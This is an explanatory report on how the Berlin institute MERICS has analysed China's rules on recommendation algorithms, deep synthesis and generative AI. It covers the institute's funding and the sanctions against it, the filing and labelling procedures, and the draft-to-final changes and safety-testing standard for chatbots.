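# MERICS on China's AI regulation: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI

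## What is MERICS, and how did it first analyse China's AI governance?

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a research institute in Berlin that studies contemporary China, mainly for readers in European politics, administration and business. It published a long study of China's AI governance in June 2021, and its analysts have kept writing about the subject since. Three sets of Chinese AI rules took effect later, between March 2022 and August 2023. They cover recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in feeds and online shops; "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes; and generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots.

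### Funders, readers and sanctions

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS in November 2013. Wolfgang Rohe, who chairs the foundation's board, recalled in MERICS's *Getting China right* (2023) that Germany then had no institution whose work on present-day China was both academically sound and useful in practice. The foundation was the only funder until 2018, according to MERICS's *Advisory Board* page, and the institute began looking for other funders in 2019. By late 2023 Mercator had contributed €33 million and promised another €12 million over five years. The foundation is still MERICS's sole shareholder.

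MERICS's budget for 2024 was just under €4 million. Mercator provided 52.6 percent of the funding, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. That year the German government decided to add €500,000 annually. Project money came from German ministries, the European Commission and two British government departments, among others. The 56 member organisations, 24 of them private, together paid about €240,000, or 6 percent of the budget.

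The grant most relevant to work on AI funds the China Tech Observatory, which tracks Chinese progress in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology, quantum technology and two other fields. MERICS launched the project on 26 September 2024 with about €460,000 over three years from the German research ministry (MERICS, 2024). Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then the minister, called China a "competitor and systemic rival" in science and said the project would help Germany judge the risks of cooperation.

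None of this shows that a funder has ever changed a finding. Under the principles in its *Governance*, MERICS refuses money from anyone who seeks to control its results and does not lobby on particular legislation. Funders and readers more plausibly affect which questions it asks. A ministry that worries about research cooperation wants to hear about risk, and officials in Brussels want to know how a Chinese rule compares with a European one. A rule's effects on Chinese start-ups and users are likely to get less attention.

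China sanctioned MERICS on 22 March 2021, in response to EU sanctions that day on Chinese individuals and one entity over human rights in Xinjiang, in north-west China. China's Foreign Ministry (2021) listed ten Europeans and four institutions, including MERICS, and accused them of spreading "lies and disinformation". It barred the individuals and their families from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao and restricted their business with China, but set out no separate terms for the institutions. MERICS (2021) regretted the decision and rejected the allegations. The European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs* records that China lifted the measures against members of the Parliament in 2025. MERICS was still on the list on 1 May that year, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite the partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025).

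Sanctions don't seem to have led MERICS to read every move by Beijing in the worst light. Its August 2023 comment on the generative AI rules was titled "China's censors back down on generative AI". The practical effect on research is probably a larger worry than bias. Analysts with limited access to China rely on what China publishes, so they can study its rules more easily than its enforcement, which often isn't public. Sanctions are only part of the problem. In the MERICS podcast *The challenge of obtaining information from China, with Vincent Brussee*, the guest named geopolitics as a big factor but also pointed to causes within the Chinese political system.

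The three authors who recur in this work are Vincent Brussee, Rebecca Arcesati and Wendy Chang. Brussee was an analyst at MERICS from 2020 to 2023 and then began a doctorate on Chinese policy-making, according to Leiden University's *Vincent Brussee* page. Arcesati wrote the 2021 study, co-wrote the 2023 comment with Brussee, and now co-leads a MERICS research programme. Chang, a senior analyst, mostly covers the technology and the companies. She was a software engineer in Berlin and San Francisco before joining MERICS, according to its *Wendy Chang* page.

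### How China makes rules for AI

Writers on China use "party-state" to mean the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. The most important agency for AI rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which led the drafting of all three sets of rules and shares the work with other ministries. A draft of the rules on recommendation algorithms (the Recommendation Provisions) put the CAC alone in charge of administering them. The final version added more bodies, as Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) noted alongside their English translation in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*.

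Chinese legal instruments differ in who issues them and how binding they are. The national legislature passes laws. Ministries and regulators issue departmental rules, which bind companies but rank below laws. All three sets of AI rules are departmental rules. Technical standards explain in detail how to do something, such as how to ask for consent before collecting personal data. Many standards are formally voluntary, though regulators can still use them as a benchmark. The authorities also issue plans and opinions, which announce aims without imposing precise duties.

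Several of these instruments appeared within half a year. A commentary on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the dates. The legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law, which includes an article on automated decisions, on 20 August 2021. On 17 September, the CAC and eight other departments issued a guiding opinion that allowed about three years for building a system to govern algorithms. The CAC, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator issued the Recommendation Provisions on 4 January 2022. Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates the start of China's AI rule-making to these provisions, which the four agencies finalised at the end of 2021.

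The timetable dates back to July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan is best known for its aim of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for an initial system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies by 2025, along with a framework for security assessment, and for the system to be comprehensive by 2030. Because the plan listed laws alongside norms and policies, the timetable did not commit China to a single AI law.

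### What the 2021 study found

Four years into that timetable, China had many principles for AI and few binding rules, as Arcesati (2021) described in *Lofty principles, conflicting interests*. The study is also online as MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a title that fits its argument better.

Arcesati worked from documents. Her 69 endnotes cite government plans, white papers, company ethics codes, Chinese newspapers, WeChat posts and a review of Chinese journal articles in the country's largest academic database, but no interviews of her own. For surveillance she relied on others' investigations, mainly those by IPVM (a trade publication on video surveillance), Human Rights Watch and The New York Times. Most of the access dates fall between September 2020 and January 2021, so she had done much of the reading before the sanctions.

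She first argues that Beijing does not dictate AI governance entirely from the top. In June 2019, the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the most official set of principles, eight in all, including fairness, privacy and "agile governance". Two of the seven members of its AI governance committee were executives, one from the online retailer JD.com and the other from the facial recognition company Megvii. Universities and companies had also worked on the Beijing AI Principles under a state-backed research institute, and an industry alliance led by a government think tank had produced a self-discipline pledge. Local governments also played a part. By March 2021, the ministry had named 15 pilot zones for AI, some with their own ethics projects. Shanghai had a working group on governance, while Hangzhou concentrated on standards for autonomous vehicles and city management.

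Baidu, Tencent and Megvii all had ethics codes, but Arcesati found that few firms had turned such commitments into concrete steps. Megvii had gone further than most by creating an ethics committee, but one of the foreign experts it listed as a member said he had never joined. Scholars were also active, and several advised the government. Most of the papers Arcesati reviewed discussed concepts and proposed frameworks, and few critically examined particular applications.

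The CAC is nearly absent from the study. It appears in the endnotes but not among the organisations on the timeline, where the science ministry, the standards committees and the industry ministry's think tank are prominent. Within months, the CAC was leading the drafting of binding rules. Arcesati had described the institutions that wrote principles, but the power to enforce lay largely with other bodies.

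Her account of public pressure has held up better. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called ZAO caused an outcry over privacy and copyright almost as soon as it came out. Regulators ordered its parent company to make corrections, and WeChat restricted access to the app. That November the authorities issued rules that required online audio and video services to review and label content made with deep learning, and banned using it for fake news. The later deep synthesis rules also required labelling. Facial recognition followed a similar course. In a 2019 survey, more than 70 percent of respondents were worried about privacy, and a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face-scanning entrance and won. Lawmakers and several cities then tightened the rules on biometric data.

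Arcesati wrote that the November 2019 rules were "apparently" a reaction to ZAO. They came quickly, three months later, but the state also had its own reasons to fear fabricated video, so public anger and official interest both favoured regulation. She also noted that citizens won limits on apps and wildlife parks, but the police kept their access to data.

### Three cases and one gap

To see whether principles were put into practice, Arcesati looked at healthcare, autonomous driving and public security. Healthcare was the most regulated of the three, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. Officials treated medical AI as medical equipment and extended existing product assessments to it, including criteria for devices that use deep learning. This approach covered data security and safety but not bias, meaning results that are systematically worse for some groups because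 the training data are flawed or unrepresentative. Ethics committees in the health system had no authority over most developers, which were technology firms. In several provinces and cities, they also lacked technical knowledge of AI.

After fatal accidents in China and abroad raised worries about the safety of autonomous driving, the state planning commission cut back its earlier market-share targets in a February 2020 strategy. Regulators aimed to finish a basic system of standards by 2025. Baidu, the state's chosen champion in autonomous driving, did much of the technical work and joined ten other international companies in a white paper on safety. Crashes hurt both the state and the industry, which may be why the principle of safety was fairly easy to turn into test rules and specifications.

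For public security, the 2017 plan had called for "intelligent monitoring", and the police were a large customer for AI companies. In Xinjiang, where China held at least one million Muslims in camps, the authorities used AI alongside ordinary policing to track Uighurs and other minorities, although people still decided whom to call a terrorist. Researchers and journalists had linked Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk to software that tracks minorities, and Alibaba had developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs. Megvii therefore appears in the study as a member of the ministry's governance committee, a company with its own ethics code, and a company tied to ethnic profiling.

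Arcesati's main finding from these cases was a large gap between broad ethical principles and their enforcement through laws, standards or company rules. The gap differs from case to case. In healthcare, giving ethics committees wider powers and better expertise would narrow it. In public security, the state both writes the principles and buys the product, so placing more duties on companies would help little.

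She thought the gap existed elsewhere too but was "particularly pronounced" in China because the Party sees AI as a core means of governing. The study includes no comparable cases from other countries, so this comparison rests on her reading of the Party's aims. That reading also led her to advise Europe to engage cautiously with Chinese counterparts.

### Why ethics and surveillance coexist

Arcesati argued that China's leadership sees no contradiction between its talk of AI ethics and its use of AI for surveillance, while granting that the talk can look hypocritical. In Party thinking, national security and stability are the highest collective goods and come before privacy, transparency and individual rights. The Party also claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective. It can therefore sincerely want AI that does not cheat consumers or injure passengers and still use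 AI against people it has declared a threat to everyone else, such as the Uighurs, because it sees both as part of protecting the majority.

She read the official vocabulary the same way. "Human rights" in the 2019 principles does not imply liberal democratic values, and "societal security" means stability as the Party defines it. The 2017 plan itself proposed using AI for social control, including to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes".

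This is an interpretation of published texts, and nobody outside the leadership can check how sincere the concern is. But it leads to a testable prediction that new rules will restrict companies heavily and the state only lightly. Data protection already fitted this pattern in 2021. The draft privacy law formally applied to government bodies too, but Arcesati expected it to restrain them little because they could always invoke national security or the public interest.

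### Later publications

Much of what MERICS has published on AI since then concerns chips, models and industrial policy, and the pieces on the rules themselves are few and mostly short. These are the main items on or close to the subject, largely from two of the institute's topic pages, MERICS's *Digital China* and MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology*:

- January 2022: "China's new algorithm rules break regulatory ground globally", an item in a MERICS news brief
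- 9 August 2023: "China's censors back down on generative AI", by Arcesati and Brussee, also in The Diplomat
- 16 November 2023: "AI entanglements", a report on European-Chinese research collaboration
- From September 2024: the China Tech Observatory, whose page MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* has a timeline of AI policy and rules up to January 2026
- 13 December 2024: a profile by Arcesati of the Shanghai AI Lab and its work on AI safety
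- 22 July 2025: "China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence", a report by Chang, Arcesati and Antonia Hmaidi
- 26 February 2026: "China's next five-year bet on AI", by Arcesati
- 27 July 2026: "Xi addresses China and the world in rare public speech on AI", by Arcesati

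## What do the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis require?

Arcesati's study implied that new rules would restrict companies heavily and the state lightly, and the first two sets of rules fit that prediction. Both apply to "internet information services", which include social media, online shops and ride-hailing. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, pointed out in DigiChina's *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations* (2021) that the draft rules on recommendation algorithms were not meant to cover government bodies' own use of algorithms.

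### Recommendation algorithms

The Recommendation Provisions took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 2, in the translation by Toner and colleagues, covers five kinds of algorithm and leaves room for others:

- Generative or synthetic algorithms produce or alter content.
- Personalised recommendation algorithms pick items for a particular user, such as news alerts based on past clicks.
- Ranking and selection algorithms put items in order, such as products in an online shop.
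- Search filters decide which results a user gets.
- Dispatching and decision-making algorithms assign work, such as food orders to couriers.

Under Article 17, a provider must offer either a service that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch algorithmic recommendation off. If the user switches it off, the provider must stop the recommendations immediately. Users can also choose or delete the tags that a service uses to target them, such as "fad follower". When an algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the provider must give them an explanation.

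Apps quickly added switches for turning off personalised recommendations. A Chinese IT professional tried them on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao and described the results in a 2022 commentary, which CSIS translated as *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*. But several big apps had hidden the option so well that even someone who knew what to look for needed a while to find it. In DigiChina's discussion of the draft, Helen Toner, then at Georgetown University, raised a different problem. Tags are only a small part of how Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, chooses videos. What people watch, and for how long, matters at least as much, and Douyin could hardly display all that in a form that users could edit. She expected users' only real choice to be turning personalisation off altogether, which few would want on an app built around it.

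Companies must also promote approved values. Article 6 requires them to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", a Party phrase for uplifting and politically acceptable content. Article 11 applies this especially to prominent places such as front pages, trending searches and pop-up windows, and requires a way for staff to intervene manually. Yet Article 14 forbids companies to hide information or manipulate rankings to influence public opinion. Platforms must therefore favour approved content in their trending lists but may not manipulate those lists to promote other views.

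According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), a history published by the Carnegie Endowment, these clauses address the concern that first led to the rules. In older media the Party could always hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao, which by 2016 was China's most popular news app, selected stories by algorithm. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, founder of its parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, rebutted him the same month and ran three articles against recommendation algorithms in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

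Other articles protect particular groups. Providers may not lead minors into online addiction or push content that might make them imitate dangerous behaviour (Article 18). They must adapt services to older people's needs and watch for fraud against them (Article 19). Companies that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and improve the algorithms that allocate orders and set pay and hours (Article 20). Article 21 bans unreasonable price differences based on a customer's habits. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's discussion, described platforms that charged more to repeat customers or people with expensive phones.

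Advisers who had helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the provision on workers was added because of a September 2020 article in the magazine Renwu and the public outcry over it. The article reported that delivery apps set times so tight that couriers ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. An engineering manager at one of the platforms told Sheehan that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan, one of the two dominant platforms, later said in its public filing that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. Sheehan did not establish whether couriers were better off, and anecdotal evidence suggested that the work was still gruelling. Police also often detained couriers who led strikes.

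After publishing the August 2021 draft, regulators added the article on older people and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour. They also removed the draft's explicit ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final text.

The fines are trivial for companies with billions in turnover. Creemers calculated that the draft allowed a maximum of 30,000 yuan (about $4,600) for ordinary infringements, and the final version raised this to 100,000 yuan. That fine applies to breaches of the switch-off right, the filing duty and the general ban on designing algorithms to cause addiction, among others. For the articles on minors, older people, workers and prices, and for the duty to promote approved values, the Provisions set no fine of their own and refer regulators to other laws. The fines alone therefore do not show that Beijing cares more about ideology than about consumers.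 Regulators also have stronger tools than fines, which they used against ByteDance in 2018.

### Deep synthesis and the ZAO controversy

In February 2019, six months before the face-swapping app ZAO came out, a user known as "Face Change Bro" put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television series. The clip went viral, and by April a subcommittee of the legislature had proposed amending the civil code to stop people from faking someone's likeness with information technology. ZAO then extended the problem from celebrities to anyone with a phone. Sheehan considers the November 2019 rules on online audio and video hasty, with vague labelling duties that later rules had to spell out.

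MERICS analysts reported in The Diplomat in 2023 that regulators ordered ZAO "off the shelves" almost as soon as it became popular. This detail is wrong, or at least unsupported. Arcesati's earlier study described only an order to make corrections, and Sheehan's history, which covers the episode closely, doesn't mention a removal order either.

In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind WeChat, proposed "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term than "deepfake", which it argued unfairly stigmatised a useful technology. The CAC adopted the term but gave its rules a much wider scope, covering generated text and image enhancement as well as face swaps. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's attempt to soften the debate may therefore have backfired. In principle, the rules already covered chatbots when the ministries signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released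 ChatGPT.

The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), as translated by AGORA, put most duties on the service provider. It must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, for example through a phone or identity card number. It must review what users type in and what the system produces, keep a database of features for recognising illegal or "negative" content, and report such content to the authorities. It can warn offending users, restrict them or close their accounts. If someone uses the service to spread false information, the provider must refute it. App stores must check that a service has completed its filing and security assessment.

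Users have fewer duties, but they may not make or spread fake news or prohibited information. Nobody may remove or conceal the labels. "Technical supporters", the firms that supply the underlying technology, share the duties on training data and on checking algorithms.

Article 14 requires a provider whose tool edits faces or voices to prompt the user to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The article does not require the provider to obtain the consent itself or to check that the user did, so a dishonest user can click past the prompt. The person whose face is used may have a better remedy in court. According to DuckDuckGoose's *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test*, a vendor's blog post, China's highest court treats generating and using a recognisable digital figure of someone without consent as an infringement of personality rights,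 and gives voices similar protection.

The deep synthesis rules require two kinds of label. Article 16 requires providers to add a mark that does not interfere with use, in effect a hidden watermark, to everything their users generate or edit. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where content might confuse or mislead the public. Its list includes chatbots that simulate a person, imitated voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. For less risky content, providers only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

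### How the algorithm registry works

The public-opinion test decides who must file. In the translated text, it covers services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", and neither set of rules defines these phrases. A news feed plainly qualifies, but a job recommender might not. The Deep Synthesis Provisions apply the same test and extend filing to technical supporters. The Recommendation Provisions set out the procedure:

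1. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the provider submits its name, the form of the service, its field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish.
2. If the documents are complete, the authorities have 30 working days to accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. If not, they refuse and explain why.
3. The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the published information.
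4. It reports any change within 10 working days and cancels the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

The same services also require a separate security assessment. As written, the rules let a company launch first and file afterwards, and regulators can refuse a filing only if its documents are incomplete.

The regulator receives far more information than the public sees. Sheehan and Du (2022) inferred this in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name every open-source and self-built dataset used for training, give its source, and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. They also uploaded the security self-assessment as a PDF. An official guide, the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, lists the self-assessment as one of four main documents,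 along with a letter of commitment, a statement on how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, and the text for publication. Sheehan and Du found that filing apparently did not give the state direct access to algorithms or code, although some observers had thought it did.

The CAC published the first batch of filings on 12 August 2022. The list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), gives each algorithm's name, type, company, product, main use and filing number. A linked page describes how the algorithm works, usually in terms so general that an outsider could guess them. For example, the social network Weibo said that its trending list adds up the popularity of searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient", but did not give the coefficient's value.

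That batch contained 30 algorithms from 24 companies, according to *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. The algorithms ran in 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini programs, all aimed at consumers. Linklaters had expected mostly news and content services but also found algorithms that recommend jobs, arrange food delivery and turn speech into text. It couldn't tell whether companies were filing out of caution or provincial offices were interpreting the test broadly.

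More batches followed, including one of 39 algorithms in April 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert. The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), covers 1,245 filed generative AI services and 955 registered applications built on them by 31 October 2026, but gives no total for the algorithm registry. The registry closed nine days later. A single system now takes filings for algorithms, deep synthesis, generative AI and blockchain services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026).

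The filing portal went online on 1 March 2022, the day the Recommendation Provisions took effect, as China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reported that month. MERICS dates the launch to August 2022, which is when the first batch of filings was published.

Under the text of the rules, a filing number proves only that a company submitted complete documents, not that anyone tested the algorithm or checked the self-assessment. The authorities can cancel a filing and fine a company that lied, but they may not have been well placed to notice a lie. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance staff "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" in a meeting with CAC officials. MERICS's timeline and its analysts' article in The Diplomat both describe companies as submitting algorithms "for review", which suggests a closer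 inspection than the 2022 rules provided for. Chinese lawyers disagree about the legal status of filing, according to Liu (2025), whose Chinese law article, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, also criticises the unclear scope of the required content and the lack of a proper disclosure mechanism.

### Information control, social harm and licensing

In MERICS's *China's censors back down on generative AI*, Arcesati and Brussee wrote that information control is a major part of how Beijing sees algorithms, alongside addiction, financial risk, scams and the needs of older people. The legal texts support this view. A month earlier, the Carnegie Endowment had similarly described information control as a central goal of all three sets of rules and listed price discrimination and workers' rights among the other issues they address.

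Sheehan's history gives the order of events, which the short MERICS comment leaves out. Worry about content started the process, and most of the social provisions came later. Journalists and sociologists put couriers on the agenda. The ban on monopolistic behaviour probably came from the market regulator, which signed the final version but not the draft. The rules do have mixed aims, partly because of public pressure and bargaining between agencies, but the CAC's own priority was clearer. The day before the rules took effect, its notice stressed control over services that can influence public opinion, as reported in TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022).

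It is harder to judge how well the social provisions work in practice. The Chinese commentator who looked for the off switch also doubted that regulators could verify companies' internal audits. The effects of a recommendation algorithm are less visible than a banned post because they show up only in statistics over a long period. In April 2022 the CAC launched a campaign, and DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the 'Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms' Special Action* (2022) translates its instructions to provincial offices. Campaigns let regulators choose when to act and against whom, which makes selective enforcement likely. They can still change what companies do, and the delivery platforms' adjustments suggest that public pressure can too.

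MERICS has better support for calling the portal the "genesis" of the licensing system later used for generative AI. China has long kept registries of everything from construction projects to books, and these are explicitly not licences. Sheehan describes how regulators began to treat algorithm filing differently in 2023, when they refused to accept filings for generative AI models until they were satisfied that the models were safe. The formal duty had hardly changed, but the registry gave regulators a queue of applicants and a file on each, and they used it to demand more. This account concerns chatbots and does not mean that an ordinary shopping or news algorithm needed a licence in 2022.

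### Labels since September 2025

The labelling requirements in the deep synthesis rules most needed detail. On 14 September 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published draft measures and a draft mandatory standard on how to label each type of media, according to CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling*. Fraud was a main target, and experts already foresaw difficulties in applying the rules, according to AsiaNews' *China to mandate labels on AI-generated content* (2024). The CAC and three other agencies issued the final version, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 7 March 2025, and it took effect that September.

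Providers must add visible or audible labels that users can clearly perceive, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* explains. Hidden labels sit in the file's metadata. The larger change concerns the platforms that distribute content. The Recommendation Provisions already told them to label synthetic content if they discovered it unlabelled, but not how to look for it. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* describes the new procedure, which sorts content by the strength of the evidence:

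| What the platform finds | How it labels the content |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the file | Confirmed as AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user reports it as AI-generated | Possibly AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of AI | Suspected of being AI-generated |

The platform also writes its finding into the metadata, so that the next platform can read it.

A provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling in an agreement, according to SESEC's *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*. This exception weakens the scheme a little, but the content must still carry a hidden label, so a platform could catch it later. The scheme is weaker when a tool adds no hidden label or someone removes it, because the platform then depends on user reports and its own detection.

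Evidence on compliance is thin. In February 2026, five months after the measures took effect, internet regulators were cracking down on false information that carried no AI label, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Unlabelled content was evidently still common enough to need a crackdown, but this is little help in estimating what share of AI content carries a label.

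## Why did China soften its generative AI rules, and did MERICS judge the effect correctly?

The rules on generative AI went from draft to final text in three months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*. The final Interim Measures followed on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. The CAC's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows that six more bodies signed the final text: the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator.

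### What changed between the draft and the final text

The comparison below uses Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), and the translation of the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
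|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public only |
| Security assessment and filing | All public services, before launch | Services that meet the public-opinion test, with no mention of launch |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
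| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Bad output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Overreliance and addiction | Prevent them among all users | Prevent them among minors |
| Fine where no other law sets a penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
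| Issued by | The CAC | The CAC and six other bodies |

The change to the training data clause mattered most to developers. No company can guarantee the truth of billions of pieces of text, and Chinese AI experts had asked for major revisions to the clause, according to MERICS's August 2023 comment. MERICS gives the new wording as "sufficient measures", but both translations use "effective measures", which is slightly more demanding.

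Other changes softened the rules less than they seem to. The final text dropped the three-month deadline, but providers now have to act "promptly" and must also report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not require. The 100,000 yuan fine is gone, but regulators can still use the penalties in China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. They can also suspend a service, which would hurt a chatbot company far more than the fine. The final text also dropped the clause on verifying users' identities, but the deep synthesis rules still require it.

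Even the change in scope may be smaller than the English translation suggests. The draft's Chinese sentence could mean that the rules covered only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. If so, the final version clarified the scope but exempted almost no one new.

Users lost some protection in the final rules. The draft banned providers from building profiles of users based on what they typed and how they used the service. The final text only bans collecting unnecessary personal information and illegally keeping or sharing what users enter.

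### Who is exempt

The Interim Measures exempt organisations in any sector, including companies and universities, that develop or use generative AI but do not offer it to the public in mainland China. MERICS's comment gave medical diagnosis and industrial automation as examples of exempt uses, which is right only if the public has no access to the system. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model only for its own doctors is exempt. If a company puts the same model into a symptom-checking app for patients, the Interim Measures apply, and the company must also file if the app meets the public-opinion test.

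Mercedes-Benz and Tesla had to register their AI assistants before offering them in China, according to MLex's *Mercedes, Tesla become first foreign carmakers cleared for AI services in China* (2025).

The comment also overstated the exemption by saying that the new rules exempted such uses "from scrutiny". These uses are exempt only from these measures, and other rules still apply. For example, Arcesati's own 2021 study had described how Chinese officials regulate medical AI as medical equipment.

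It isn't always clear what counts as public. The Interim Measures cover services that a company provides through a programming interface, often to other businesses. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that industry insiders said regulators interpret "public" fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for companies.

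### Why the CAC gave way

Arcesati and Brussee attributed the retreat mainly to geopolitics. The CAC had rarely regulated a technology in which China was competing so directly with the United States. In October 2022 the US government had restricted exports of the advanced chips that Chinese firms needed to train models, and strict rules at home would have added to those firms' difficulties. The two analysts thought these pressures made the regulation one of the most heavily amended in the CAC's history.

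The final text fits this explanation. It calls for equal emphasis on development and security, and encourages domestic chips, shared computing power and wider access to public data. Several of the new signatories are responsible for industry, science or economic planning. Arcesati (2024), in *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, said more cautiously that the CAC had "partly relaxed" the burden, "likely" to support domestic developers. In July 2023, Qiheng Chen had reached a similar view in The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, but still considered control the main purpose.

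How the decision came about is less clear. The CAC approved the measures at its own meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period closed. Officials may already have accepted the case for changes by then, or the text may have kept changing until the other bodies signed in July.

The CAC also cared about more than censorship, so it would be too simple to say that it just gave in to ministries that wanted growth. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, the CAC has compared what new technology could do for China's place in the world with what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain's.

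In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the balance between control and growth has shifted back and forth since 2017 with China's view of its own technological and economic position. Their theory predicts leniency in 2023, when ChatGPT had just made China look behind. It also implies that Beijing could tighten the rules again once it feels more confident, a possibility MERICS did not consider in its comment.

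### How filing became approval

The draft required a security assessment before launch. The final text dropped the word "before" and referred companies to the filing procedure for recommendation algorithms, which lets them launch first and file afterwards. On paper, this was one of the largest concessions.

In practice, the regulator kept the check before launch. Bit Wise reviewed Chinese documents and interviewed lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process between April and June 2024. They described two filings:

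1. The company files in the ordinary algorithm registry, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, the company also makes a "large model" filing. This includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company gives the provincial internet regulator accounts for testing the model.
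4. Officials, or agencies working for them, test it. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and tries again.

The lawyers agreed that the tests focus on content but disagreed on other details, such as whether provincial offices do their own testing or just forward the documents to Beijing. The procedure also kept changing. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, but some may get stuck in repeated testing and adjustment for a long time.

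A technical standard, TC260-003, tells companies how to do their self-assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee released it on 29 February 2024, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and the start-up Zhipu helped draft it, so the standard partly reflects what large developers thought they could manage. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and copyright infringement. Companies may not train on a source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard sets minimum sizes and pass rates for the checks:

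| What the company checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | – | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks |
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

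The last check covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot pass by refusing every question about China. The third allows a model to sometimes answer a question it should have refused. Before China softened the rules, MERICS's analysts had written in The Diplomat that Beijing might have to tolerate chatbots sometimes returning politically sensitive information. The pass rates show that Beijing has accepted a small amount of this risk, at least in the companies' own tests.

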